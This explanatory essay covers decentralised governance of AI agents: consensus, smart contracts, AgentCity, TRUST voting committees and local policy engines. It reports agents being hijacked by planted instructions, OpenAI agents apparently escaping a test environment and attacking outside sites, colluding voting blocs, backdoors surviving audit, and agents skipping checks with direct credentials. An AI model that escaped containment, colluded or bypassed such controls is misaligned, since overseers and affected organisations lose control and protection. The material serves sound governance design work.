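# Decentralised governance of AI agents: consensus, fault tolerance and the cost in speed

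## What it means to govern AI agents by consensus

Decentralised governance of AI agents means that several independent parties, rather than one, set and apply the limits on what autonomous software may do. It borrows from distributed computing, which has long had methods for getting many machines to agree on one answer even when some of them break down, and from blockchains, which use such methods to keep financial records that no single company controls. Some designers want to apply both to AI because companies are starting to run agents that may have to deal with other companies' agents, and no one company has authority over all of them. But agreement among machines takes time and agents act quickly, so much of the debate is over whether the protection justifies the delay, and which parts of governance need agreement at all.

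### Agents, actions and swarms

An agent is a software system built on a language model that takes actions through tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, describe a loop in which the system plans a step, acts on its environment, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has no such loop. The model inside an agent only produces output, usually text. Software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that output into an action, such as making a payment or changing a file, and feeds the result back to the model. Governance depends on the gap between the model's output and its effect, where another program can block the action.

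An action is one tool call that can change something outside the agent, such as placing an order or deleting a record. Looking up a price is not an action because it only reads information.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the older meaning of "swarm", a large number of simple agents whose joint behaviour goes beyond anything the individual agents reason out, and mentions an optimisation method based on ant colonies as a well-known example. Agents built on language models are not simple, and recent swarms need not be large. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for groups that have three members in its main tests. At each turn every agent submits a bid and the highest bidder acts, without a manager agent handing out the work. Neither meaning involves a manager, so a swarm can be defined as a group of agents that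 work together without one controller directing each step.

The auction in that system determines whose turn it is, but it doesn't set rules about which actions are forbidden. A swarm can therefore organise its own work without central control and still be subject to a single checker that one company owns. Similarly, a tightly managed team of agents can work under rules that twenty companies voted on.

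Sources disagree on how many swarms already cross company lines. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, write that agents with different owners already form supply chains and delegate work to one another, but they state this as background to a design. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Most firms had agents working side by side, or one agent handing a customer's query to another. In one of their examples, Pactum's agents negotiate on behalf of the retailer Walmart, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues also report that consumers' own agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' services. On that evidence, the designers of cross-company governance are building ahead of demand, though perhaps not by much.

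### Governing agents while they run

Run-time governance limits what an agent can get done, whatever its model produces, while training shapes what the model tends to do. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, makes the same distinction, with a design that governs the actions people delegate to agents rather than the model's behaviour. The basic tool is per-action enforcement, or allowing or refusing each action before it takes effect. This is usually done by a policy engine, ordinary software that checks a proposed action against written rules. Agents work faster than human reviewers can follow, as Reid and colleagues point out, so people can review only a few of the actions themselves.

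A policy engine that checks an agent's actions one at a time also needs a history of the session. Tallam gives the case of an agent that reads a confidential document and later tries to send a message outside the company. The message might be harmless on its own, but the engine may need to refuse it if the agent has already read the document. A yes or no is often too crude, so Tallam's design adds six other responses: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, or roll back something already done.

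The relevant history is easy to supply when one company runs one agent. Supplying it gets harder when that history is spread across thirty agents and several owners, and dividing governance into three jobs then helps.

To govern AI agents, someone has to make the rules, someone or some program has to decide whether a given action may go ahead, and someone has to keep a record of what happened. In a company's expenses system, the directors set the spending limit, a finance clerk approves each claim and the accounts department keeps the ledger. With agents, each of these jobs can be done by one party or by many, and the choice can differ from job to job. Ten firms could vote on the rules once a quarter and then let a single machine apply them. Or one firm could write the rules and check actions itself, but have outsiders keep the records so that it cannot secretly change them.

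The jobs also run on very different timescales. Rules may stand for months, while decisions on actions arrive every few seconds, and a record can wait an hour if nobody needs it sooner. A procedure that takes a minute would be fast enough for setting rules but far too slow for deciding on actions.

Decentralised governance in the stronger sense needs several owners as well as several machines. Tallam's architecture makes each decision in one component, carries it out through four others (for network, identity, endpoint and data) and ties them all to a tamper-evident record. Engineers would call this a distributed system, but one enterprise owns all of it, so a business partner who distrusts that enterprise gains little from the number of components.

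### Governing a swarm and governing by a swarm

Writers use "swarm governance" for two different things, and both belong to the subject.

In one sense, governing a swarm of AI agents means setting rules for it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents represented simulated members of the public and drafted policies on "AI swarm governance". Over 1,000 deliberations, the drafts included human approval for high-stakes actions, penalties for agents that cause harm within a swarm, and protections like those for whistleblowers. Such rules don't require the swarm to take part in making them.

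In the other use, the swarm does the governing. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot swarm that votes on its own membership. The members are small wheeled robots, not language-model agents, and most of the tests ran in simulation. The robots wander over black and white tiles and pool their estimates of how much of the floor is white. About every eight minutes, or sooner if prompted, each robot with voting rights submits a list of the members it suspects of being faulty or hostile, and the system expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. No outside operator takes part. The vote covers who may stay in the swarm, while each robot still chooses its own movements.

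When a swarm governs itself, the robots under suspicion also vote. In these experiments, hostile robots voted against honest robots whose estimates lay closest to the average. Zakir and colleagues used a probation period to counter this. The swarm mistakenly expelled fewer honest robots when newcomers had to supply ten valid estimates before voting, rather than one.

### The vocabulary of consensus

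Consensus is a procedure by which many machines settle on one shared decision or record even when some of them fail. Unlike consensus in the everyday sense, it requires only that the machines end up with the same answer, not that anyone is persuaded.

A validator is a machine or agent that votes in a consensus procedure. Validators may be separate from the agents being governed, or they may be the same machines, as in the robot swarm.

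Engineers classify failures by how the faulty participant might behave. In a crash fault, it stops and sends nothing more, as when a robot's battery runs flat. In a Byzantine fault, it may behave arbitrarily, which includes lying and sending different messages to different peers. Zakir and colleagues programmed two types of Byzantine robot in a swarm estimating the share of white tiles, which was actually 25%. One type always reported 0%, which is easy to spot. The other exploited an earlier defence, whose published rule rejected any report more than 0.10 from the swarm's average. It always reported a value 0.09 below the average, with a little random noise, which lowered the estimate without breaking the rule. Byzantine faults take more work to guard against because every message from the faulty participant can look acceptable.

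A quorum is the number of votes needed for a decision to count. A higher quorum makes it harder for a few dishonest agents to push a decision through, but it also means that fewer missing votes are enough to block one.

Finality is the point after which a recorded decision can no longer be reversed under the protocol's assumptions. Trading partners can then rely on a payment, but a theft can't be reversed either. Algithami (2026) warns in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that an agent's mistake on a public blockchain becomes a permanent loss, whereas an administrator could correct it in an ordinary database.

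*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) defines a blockchain as a ledger that a network of peers maintains through consensus, with no trusted central authority and a single history that participants can only add to. Consensus does not require a blockchain. For example, three companies could have their databases vote on a shared total without using one.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run identically by all its validators. It need not be a contract in the legal sense. Algithami stresses that language models fit badly with this design because they can give different outputs for the same input, while every validator must compute the same result from the same transaction. In practice, a model proposes or votes, and the smart contract counts the votes and applies the outcome.

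A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a body whose members vote on rules and funds held in smart contracts. The members have mostly been people, such as holders of a digital currency who vote on how to spend a common treasury, but Zakir and colleagues made robots the members.

AgentCity, the system that Ruan and Zhang propose, combines most of these parts. Agents deliberate and vote on working rules, which take the form of smart contracts. Deterministic software does the work within those contracts, and each agent can be traced to a human owner, who bears the sanctions. Only people can write or amend the top layer of contracts. Although the design relies heavily on a blockchain, which records payments and reputation scores, the deliberation happens off it.

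### Three firms, thirty agents, one limit

In an invented example, three small manufacturers buy packaging and freight together to get a better price. Each firm runs 10 agents, and the firms have agreed that all 30 together may spend no more than $9,000 a day. Each agent takes one action every 2 seconds.

That is 15 actions a second across the group, or 54,000 an hour. If the agents ran continuously, they would take 1,296,000 actions a day, and the spending limit would allow less than one cent for each, so most actions cannot be purchases. Agents mostly put stock on hold, change delivery dates, cancel orders and message suppliers, and they occasionally spend money.

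Reid and colleagues call this federated governance, in which several organisations work under a common framework, but each governs its own agents and none can access the others' systems. The spending rule is simple, but keeping the total current is difficult. Suppose the group has spent $8,900 by four in the afternoon, and two agents from different firms each propose an $80 purchase in the same second. Either purchase alone fits under the limit, but together they bring the total to $9,060, which is over it. If each purchase is checked against the $8,900 figure, the checks will approve both.

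The check on a purchase could sit in any of three places.

The agent's own firm could run the policy engine on the same machine as the agent, so the agent gets its answer without a network request. The engine has an exact figure for that agent's spending, but its figures for the other 29 agents are only as current as the last update. The other two firms also have to trust that the engine's owner has not tampered with it.

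It could sit at one shared gateway through which all 30 agents send their proposed actions. The gateway keeps the only running total, processes the two $80 purchases in turn and refuses the second. One of the three firms, or an outsider all three accept, has to operate it. If agents need its approval to act, a gateway outage stops all 30.

The check could instead be a vote of validators run by the three firms, with the quorum set so that no firm can reach it alone and control the count. The validators agree on one total and one order of purchases, so the second $80 purchase also fails. The agent has to wait while the validators exchange messages, and how long depends on the protocol and the distance between the machines.

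The $9,000 figure is a rule, and the firms can agree on it by vote wherever the check is made. They can also keep a joint record of purchases under any of the three arrangements. Designs for real agents differ mainly in how much else, besides the rules and the record, is decided by agreement.

Advocates of governing by consensus want validators from all the parties to vote on the rules and on important actions, so that no single party has to be trusted or stay online. Advocates of deciding locally want a policy engine close to the agent to check each action immediately, without waiting for other parties to vote. Advocates of a hybrid want to use consensus for decisions that can wait, such as setting rules and budgets or settling accounts, and a local check for individual actions.

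## The case for decentralised governance: no single point of failure, no single party to trust

The case for governing agents by consensus starts with ownership. A company can limit its own agents by changing their instructions, revoking their passwords or switching them off, but it can't do any of this to a supplier's agents. Ruan and Zhang write, "An agent owned by another party cannot be prompt-constrained," and note that the popular software frameworks for building teams of agents are built on the assumption that one organisation owns every agent, writes the rules and can inspect everything.

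Firms whose agents work together could pick one party to make and apply the rules for everyone. Advocates of consensus object that this party could break down, favour itself or hide what it did, and the others would have little recourse. If several parties have to agree, one outage or one dishonest operator is not enough to stop or corrupt the system.

### Where one organisation's authority ends

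In their August 2026 study, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. Agents share the most under singular governance, where one organisation controls them all. Federated governance comes next, as with the three manufacturers and their shared $9,000 limit. Agents share the least in open environments, where they meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, and any governance is polycentric, meaning that it comes from many separate centres. Reid and colleagues conclude that the further a company moves from singular governance, the fewer of the useful controls it holds itself.

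The manufacturers know one another and can sign a contract, but an unknown firm's agent that contacts them over the open internet has not signed one.

These tiers support the claim that one company's authority has limits, but they don't show that consensus should replace it. Members of a federation can appoint a single operator, much as sellers in an online marketplace accept the marketplace's rules. The argument for consensus is stronger where the members can't agree on an operator, or where there is no defined membership to appoint one.

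Ruan and Zhang also argue that agents need enforceable rules, and that the participants should write them. They cite Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. In her experiments with people, groups achieved 37% efficiency when they could not communicate, and 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. In a replication with language-model agents, the agents reached full efficiency when they had both agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk. This is good evidence for enforceable rules, but weaker evidence about who should enforce them, since a single trusted operator could also apply penalties that the group had voted for.

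In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal status, so nobody can sue it for breaking a contract as a company could sue a partner. Xu proposes that a smart contract hold the payment when one agent hires another to run a computation. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money. Neither agent has to trust the other, although both have to trust the contract's code and the blockchain that runs it.

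A smart contract can remove the need to trust a single party when software can check the result. It can't check whether a pallet of cardboard reached a warehouse, so somebody has to report the delivery, and the buyer has to trust whoever reports it.

Advocates also disagree about whether an agent should have an owner. Xu wants agents to hold money and build reputations independently of any human, with a damaged reputation as the penalty for default. But Xu wants anyone to be able to create a new identity without permission, so an agent with a ruined reputation could presumably start again under another name. Ruan and Zhang avoid this problem by making a human owner pay.

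### What an outage of a central controller would do

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, tried to quantify the risk of a single point of failure. They designed a central control system to register a hospital's agents, settle conflicts between them, restrict their access to patient data, check their actions against rules and retire old agents. No hospital runs this system yet, so they simulated it for three invented healthcare organisations, which started with 4, 10 and 22 agents. They ran 1,000 simulations of six months of operation for each organisation under each of four forms of governance. Every month, the program generated random incidents, such as an agent straying outside its approved role or an attacker trying to hijack one with planted instructions.

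The central system cut incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. Prakash and colleagues then assumed that it had a 0.5% chance of an outage each month and that an outage would reduce its ability to detect problems by 70%. During outages, the incident rate rose about 2.8 times.

Most of that increase seems to follow from the 70% assumption. In the simulation, the working system detected between 62% and 74% of problems, depending on the type. If it normally catches 70%, a 70% cut brings detection down to 21%, and the share of problems it misses rises from 30% to 79%, or about 2.6 times as many. A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most, but not how often real control systems fail or how much protection survives when they do, because Prakash and colleagues chose those values themselves.

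Prakash and colleagues also didn't simulate a decentralised system, so the 2.8 figure isn't evidence that one would do better. Central control does fairly well on their own numbers. With a 0.5% chance of an outage each month, an organisation would expect one every 200 months. Even if each outage lasted a full month, outages would add less than 1% to the average number of incidents, while the system prevents more than half of incidents the rest of the time. They suggest testing outage rates of up to 2% a month, and at that rate outages would still add less than 4%.

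If many organisations relied on the same controller and it failed, they would all lose protection in the same hour, and an attacker could wait for that failure or cause it. The simulation's averages don't capture this risk because the simulation covers one organisation at a time.

Workload is another reason to spread control out. In a model by Prakash and colleagues, the overhead of central control grows roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.3, so doubling the agents multiplies the overhead by about two and a half. They suggest that large medical centres may eventually need distributed governance for this reason.

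### Capture and private records

A controller that never breaks down can still serve its owner at everyone else's expense. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* describes a community that votes on policy while an AI system allocates its money. If one provider can update the model or override its decisions, the vote has little effect. The newsletter concludes that "whoever controls the model ultimately controls the outcome." It calls for proof of how a model was trained, what instructions an agent has and what it did, and assurance that the provider can't alter the agent later.

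The publisher, a16z crypto, has money at stake. It is the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and invests in blockchain companies, which would gain if agents came to depend on blockchains. To their credit, the authors correct a figure that favoured their case. After removing artificial trading, they put agent-driven payments through x402, a payment system for agents, at about $1.6 million a month, far below the $24 million in press reports.

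Their argument also applies to many decentralised designs. If twenty firms run validators that all use one company's language model, that company can influence every vote. Ruan and Zhang list a compromised model provider among the threats to their system, and they address it by using models from several providers.

When one company keeps the only log of what its agents did, its partners have to trust it. Ruan and Zhang measure this problem with "inspectability", the number of connections between services that a person can see divided by the number that exist. If a project has 300 connections and one firm can see 120 of them, its inspectability is 0.4. The firm can't raise that figure on its own, because the other connections are inside its partners' systems. If a public blockchain records every connection, the figure rises to 1 for everybody.

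That would show each firm which services were connected and under what limits, but not what happened inside a service. A blockchain can also preserve false entries as well as true ones. Ruan and Zhang have to assume that the software that supplies the record leaves nothing out.

ETHOS, a proposal by Tomer Jordi Chaffer and colleagues, would apply the same idea to a registry of agents. As Prakash and colleagues summarise it, smart contracts would hold the registry and evidence that each agent complies with the rules, and a decentralised process would handle disputes. A hospital could then look up a supplier's agent without relying on the supplier's word. Prakash and colleagues expect ETHOS to need heavy coordination and face barriers to adoption, and they worry that it may sort agents into risk levels too simply.

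### AgentCity: agents legislate, software executes, people judge

In AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang split power so that no single participant can write a rule, carry it out and judge the result. Agents vote on the working rules, but these cover only how to divide up a job and what its budgets, deadlines and quality standards should be. People set the voting procedure and the way the system scores agents.

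A proposal for a new rule needs at least five agents as sponsors. A clerk agent publishes performance data, the agents take a straw poll, and up to three rounds of debate follow. At least 60% of the agents must then vote. Each agent has one vote and ranks all the proposals. The system compares the proposals in pairs, and the one preferred by more agents wins each comparison. The proposal with the most wins passes. Software checks that this proposal stays within budget, requires only abilities the agents have, respects the separation of powers and contains no contradictory steps. Another clerk agent then fills in a contract template, and a final check compares the contract with the approved text before the contract takes effect.

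Agents bid for the resulting work. With the default settings, a bid's score is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times price. Quality is the agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, multiplied by how well its skills fit the task. Price is the share of the budget the bid would save. Suppose a task has a $100 budget and two agents fit it perfectly. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that bids $90 scores 0.52. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so a $60 bid scores 0.46 and loses. The newcomer would have to bid less than $45 to win. This rewards reliable work, but it also helps established agents stay ahead. A fairness rule limits concentration, but its default setting still lets one agent in a market of fifteen take about 63% of the tasks.

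While an agent works, it must route every economically significant action through the contract. Before anyone evaluates the work, the agent submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its log, so it can't rewrite the log after a problem is found. Monitoring software compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and can freeze the agent. Because the blockchain takes time to register a freeze, a local signal can stop the agent in the meantime. If the work passes the remaining checks, the agent's reputation changes and its owner receives payment.

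Penalties fall on an agent's human owner, who also owns any tool or further agent that it creates. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, amend the top-level rules and take some or all of an owner's deposit. Ruan and Zhang reason that cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss exceeds the gain. The expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by the deposit and by the share of it that the owner would lose. With a 40% chance of detection and a $1,000 deposit of which the owner would lose half, the expected loss is $200, so the system deters only frauds worth less than that.

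The panel members also pay deposits to make them expensive to bribe. If seven members each deposit a seventh of a project's value, an attacker who needs five of them has to offer at least 71% of that value. Ruan and Zhang call such bribery irrational, but that is true only if the attacker can't steal more than 71% of the project's value.

The design removes the single controller, but its users must still trust several components. Ruan and Zhang treat the four clerk agents as trustworthy, and the clerk that turns approved proposals into contracts is especially sensitive. They estimate that if an attacker controlled both that clerk and the service that compiles its code, a hidden backdoor would have a 50–70% chance of surviving the audit, which they consider unacceptable for critical infrastructure. They also concede that AgentCity has no defence if most of the working agents turn hostile and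 the human panel is compromised too.

Both authors work for the NetX Foundation, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan describes NetX's own blockchain and its token, $NETX, which agents would use for deposits and penalties. AgentCity itself could run on other compatible blockchains.

### The AgentCity experiment

Ruan and Zhang planned a test and pre-registered it, fixing their predictions and analysis before seeing any data. Agents must work together to produce things while drawing on a shared pool of resources, which runs out if they take too much. Ruan and Zhang instruct 60% of the agents to cooperate, 25% to look after themselves and 15% to act as adversaries.

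The main experiment runs 200 agents for 200 rounds, with 250 tasks grouped into ten milestones. It compares four setups, each run ten times. The first has no rules, and the second relies on written instructions in the agents' prompts. The third adds enforcement through smart contracts, and the full system also adds financial incentives and a simulated human panel. A separate experiment compares only the full system and the setup with no rules, at six sizes from 50 to 1,000 agents.

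Halfway through each main run, the experimenters would cause a crisis by adding ten freeloading agents and a voting bloc of five, removing 20 agents with high reputations and declaring one finished milestone a failure. They would mainly compare how well cooperation lasts and how often agents deceive. Ruan and Zhang also set targets for the full system.

| Measure | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
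|---|---|---|
| Milestones completed | More than 80% | Less than 50% |
| Rounds in which the shared pool stays above the danger level | More than 90% | Less than 70% |
| Agents that take part in votes | More than 50% | Less than 20% |
| Coordinated voting blocs that the system detects | At least 80% | Less than 50% |
| Governance overhead as the population grows | Grows more slowly than the population | Grows at least as fast |

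The paper contains no results for any of these. Ruan and Zhang write that the runs, planned with 1,000 agents, are in progress and that they have not yet chosen a language model for them. They have completed only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts written in Python. The pilots showed that the game produces the intended conflict between private gain and the common good, and that the setups differ measurably.

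None of the setups has a single trusted operator applying the same rules. The experiment could therefore show that contracts and penalties work better than prompts or no rules, but it couldn't answer the central question of whether spreading control among many parties works better than giving it to one. The bloc test is also easy, since the five colluding agents submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the simplest kind of collusion to detect.

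### TRUST: a committee votes on sensitive actions

AgentCity's agents vote on rules. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also proposes voting on individual actions, by a network whose approval an agent would need before using a sensitive tool. The system is mainly designed to check the reasoning of AI models, one small piece at a time. The voters, called auditors, may be ordinary programs, language models or human experts.

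Suppose one of the manufacturers' agents wants to pay a new supplier. The system would first draw a committee at random from the available auditors of the right type. Each auditor has put down a deposit, or stake, and a larger stake raises the chance of selection. The draw uses a verifiable random function, whose result nobody can predict or rig but anyone can check afterwards, so the supplier can't know in advance whom to bribe.

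Each auditor then votes in secret to pass or fail the payment. It combines the vote with a random number, called a salt, and publishes only a hash of the two. Without the salt, anyone could compute the hashes of "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. When voting ends, the auditors reveal their votes and salts, and a smart contract checks them against the hashes. No auditor can copy the majority or change its vote after seeing the others. An auditor that refuses to reveal its vote loses its stake for that round.

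The payment goes ahead if auditors holding at least 0.66 of the committee's total stake vote to pass it. For example, if five auditors hold 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 tokens and only the largest holder votes against the payment, it passes with 0.70 of the stake. If the smallest holder also votes against it, support falls to 0.60 and the payment fails. Auditors with just over a third of the stake can therefore block an action, but passing one takes about two-thirds.

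An auditor with twice the stake is about twice as likely to be drawn for a seat, and its vote then has about twice the weight, so its expected influence is roughly four times as large. This gives wealthy auditors a considerable advantage in a system meant to avoid trusting any single party.

How well the threshold works depends on how accurate the auditors are. Huang and colleagues put the error rate at about 5% for language models and 30% for human experts. With five equal stakes, an action needs four votes to pass. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, which is a large assumption for language models, simple probability gives these results:

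| Committee of five | Safe actions wrongly refused | Harmful actions wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 5% error | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Human experts, 30% error | 47% | 3% |

The threshold makes it hard to approve something harmful, but with error-prone voters it also blocks nearly half of all harmless requests. A single human expert with the same error rate would refuse only 30% of harmless requests, but would also approve 30% of harmful ones. Human experts may take hours to answer, so TRUST can consult them only on rare, important actions.

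To keep auditors honest, the network rewards accurate ones and takes stake from malicious ones. Huang and colleagues present a proof that honest auditors profit while dishonest ones lose money. To apply the penalty, the network has to know which votes were wrong. It can measure this fairly by planting test cases with known answers among the real requests, but the real requests are harder to score. If the committee refuses the payment to the new supplier, for example, nobody finds out whether the supplier was a fraud. If the network treated the majority's view as correct, it would punish an auditor who was right when the others were wrong.

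In tests on several models and benchmarks, TRUST reached 72.4% accuracy, 4–18% better than the alternatives. It also withstood corruption among 20% of its auditors. The tests covered checking a model's reasoning, not approving payments or other live actions. The work comes from three American universities, but the paper also includes a plan to commercialise it, and the network would run on staked tokens.

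### The campaign for "proof of control"

By October 2026 the business press was covering the argument. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026), a column in Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter, reported on the Advanced AI Society, a group led by the technologist Tricia Wang. The group wants agents to prove that they are authorised to do what they are doing, and to be unable to falsify their own logs, which it calls "proof of control". Roberts presents this as a response to incidents such as OpenAI's agents escaping a closed test environment and attacking other organisations' sites.

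Wang argues that people can't review trillions of transactions, so machines will have to monitor machines, which raises the question of whose machines should do the monitoring. At present the public has to trust either the AI companies or an outside evaluator such as METR, a group that tests AI models. Wang would rely instead on tools from the cryptocurrency industry, including shared ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. For example, an agent could show that a payment was within its limit without disclosing the limit.

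Roberts acknowledges that critics could call this self-serving. The group's members include Chris Giancarlo, a former American financial regulator nicknamed "Crypto Dad", and Sheila Warren, a former cryptocurrency evangelist. It also has support from outside the industry. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the technology writer Clay Shirky sit on its advisory board, and the Linux Foundation, a long-standing home for open-source software, hosts the first version of its standard. Those names make the proposal harder to dismiss, but the column gives no test of whether it works, and Roberts says he can't judge which solution is best.

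Proof of control would protect only the systems that require it. An agent that breaks into a website through a software flaw may never have to show it. Where a system does require proof, a single machine can often check a signed authorisation without waiting for a vote. But the parties still have to agree on who may issue authorisations and on a shared record of how agents used them.

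## The case for deciding each action locally

An agent that carries a signed authorisation can show it to one machine and get an answer at once. Opponents of voting on actions want most governance to work this way. A check can prevent harm only if it finishes before the action takes effect, and an agent that has to wait for a slow check is much less useful. They would therefore put a policy engine next to the agent, which would answer from rules and facts it already holds.

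Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked at Coinbase and Twilio, argues in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM) that "governance must move at machine speed too." Chandel's team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, but every new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance reviews. Chandel objects to slow human review, and some of the remedies described use smart contracts, so the argument supports fast checks but doesn't rule out a blockchain.

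A reader objected in the comments that a system shouldn't contain its own governance, any more than a company should enforce its own laws. The reply was that people would write the rules and the software would only apply them. That answer may satisfy a company governing its own agents, but a business partner still has to trust whoever runs the software.

### What a check has to guarantee

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines a check of this kind as a function:

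authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the proposed tool call, including its parameters and context. P is the agent's "passport", which lists its identity, abilities and limits, and Π is the set of written rules. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate the call) and a signed log entry L.

The definition sets five conditions:

- The same inputs always produce the same decision, so no language model can take part in the evaluation.
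- Every valid request gets a decision.
- The decision is "deny" if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or if the rules are unavailable.
- The tool call can't run unless the decision is "allow".
- Every decision produces a signed log entry.

The first condition helps with trust as well as speed, because anyone who later obtains the same inputs can rerun the function and see whether the engine followed its rules. The fourth condition depends on the surrounding platform. If an agent also holds a password that lets it reach the bank directly, it can skip the check.

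In Raghav, Pandi and colleagues' *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the engine returns a decision and a set of obligations, so permission can also come with duties such as notifying someone or obtaining human approval.

### One email, from request to log entry

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, follow a customer-support agent that tries to email a summary to another company. Their company, Aurite AI, is testing the paper's system in a few private pilots.

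The agent needs an identity before it does anything. A small helper program running beside it, called a sidecar, obtains a credential that expires within minutes. The platform issues the credential after observing facts the agent can't choose, such as where it is running.

The agent's model then decides to send an email and fills in the recipient, subject and body. Before it can send the email, the agent must call an authorisation service over an encrypted connection. The connection also authenticates the agent, so it can't impersonate another by putting a different name in its request.

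The service evaluates the customer's rules and looks up the state of a kill switch in the same step. An operator who disables an agent therefore stops its next action without waiting for the credential to expire.

If nobody has defined this type of action, the service refuses it and records the attempt so that an operator can decide whether to write a rule for it. Oswal and Cadeddu chose to record one row per type of action instead of one per attempt because a refused agent tends to keep retrying and could fill the table.

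If the type of action is known, the service returns a yes or no, and the agent goes ahead or stops accordingly. The service also writes the decision to a signed log in which each entry includes a hash of earlier ones. The customer can export the log and verify it with a separate tool, without using Aurite's systems.

The service doesn't need to see the whole email, because a rule about emailing people outside the company depends only on the part of the address after the @ sign. In a companion paper, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), Oswal and Cadeddu describe how software on the agent's side sends only that part to the policy engine and withholds the subject and body. The log stores a hash of the full original request, so an auditor who later obtains the email can confirm that it matches. Of the 19 fields across five types of action, eight never leave the agent's side in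 raw form.

The first version of the system was meant to remove identifiers from file paths, but it let "patient-record-778812" through because the number was part of a longer name. Oswal and Cadeddu report that the system now drops the whole file name. Over many requests, even the domains of email addresses can reveal which companies a firm deals with.

Advocates of local checks make a second argument, about privacy. If validators from several firms vote on an email, each has to see enough of the request to judge it. Each of the three manufacturers might not want the others to know which suppliers it is talking to. The same filtering could hide parts of a request sent to a committee, but every member would still see the rest.

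### The latency budget

In the email example, the agent calls the authorisation service over the network. Tallam wants the policy engine to run inside the agent's process or in a sidecar instead, and uses a time budget to explain why. The table separates what Tallam measured from what the paper asserts or argues.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's whole action | About 100 milliseconds to several seconds | Stated |
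| Evaluating the rules next to the agent | Under 1 millisecond | Argued from the algorithm |
| Evaluating the rules in a test program | 0.005–0.015 milliseconds on average | Measured |
| Applying a network rule | Under 1 millisecond | Stated |
| Issuing a short-lived credential | Tens of milliseconds | Stated |
| Checking the machine the agent runs on | Under 1 millisecond from a cache, or tens to hundreds if done live | Stated |
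| Classifying individual data records | Possibly seconds | Stated |

Tallam timed 20,000 evaluations against a set of 32 rules, and 99% finished within 0.02 milliseconds. The test program only modelled the network, identity, endpoint and data systems that would carry out each decision, so the measurement covers what is probably the fastest part of the process. If issuing a credential took 30 milliseconds, that would be 2,000 times the slowest average evaluation time. The result is good evidence that a simple decision takes almost no time, but it doesn't show that a full installation would stay within the time budget.

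*AgentWall* (2026) reports a similar figure for a program that screens commands on the user's own computer. Each decision took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 at most, while the tools typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to run. The test covered only a handful of commands. In one case the program blocked a command to delete a folder when it should have asked the user, which is safer than wrongly allowing the deletion.

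Distance matters more when an action needs several checks. Tallam identifies seven points at which an engine could step in, from when the agent forms a plan to when the log entry is sealed. If each check required a network round trip of 20 milliseconds, all seven would take 140 milliseconds, which is longer than the fastest actions take. Seven local checks at 0.015 milliseconds each would take about a tenth of a millisecond. Replacing any local check with a vote would add further exchanges between validators.

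### Checking an agent that belongs to someone else

Ruan and Zhang's case for consensus began with the fact that a firm can't write the instructions for another firm's agent. A supporter of local checks can reply that the firm doesn't need to, because the outside agent still has to ask for access to the firm's warehouse or payment system, and the firm can refuse.

To do so, the engine has to know what the agent is allowed to do and on whose behalf. Tallam proposes that each request carry a signed chain of delegation. Everyone in the chain can pass on only permissions they hold, and the agent at the end has only those that every party in the chain shares:

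K* = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose a manufacturer lets its purchasing agent read stock levels, reserve goods and make payments. That agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange a delivery and passes on only the first two permissions. The freight agent can't make payments from the manufacturer's account, whatever the freight company allows it to do elsewhere. The manufacturer's engine can verify this by checking the signatures, without asking the freight company.

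In tests on 5,000 randomly generated chains, Tallam's program computed the right permissions every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the sender didn't hold. A thief with a stolen signing key could still create a valid-looking delegation. The design also leaves open how several organisations would keep one tamper-evident record of a job that crossed between them.

Deciding each action locally addresses the ownership problem well when an action affects only one firm's system. It works less well for something the firms share, such as a spending limit, because no single firm controls access to it.

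### Checks that take longer

The sub-millisecond figures apply to fixed rules with simple inputs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that richer checks may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call. For these, an engine may have to determine whether a call fits the agent's task, where its arguments came from and whether a delegation is still valid. A session can include hundreds of tool calls, and a 100-millisecond check on each of 100 calls would add 10 seconds of waiting.

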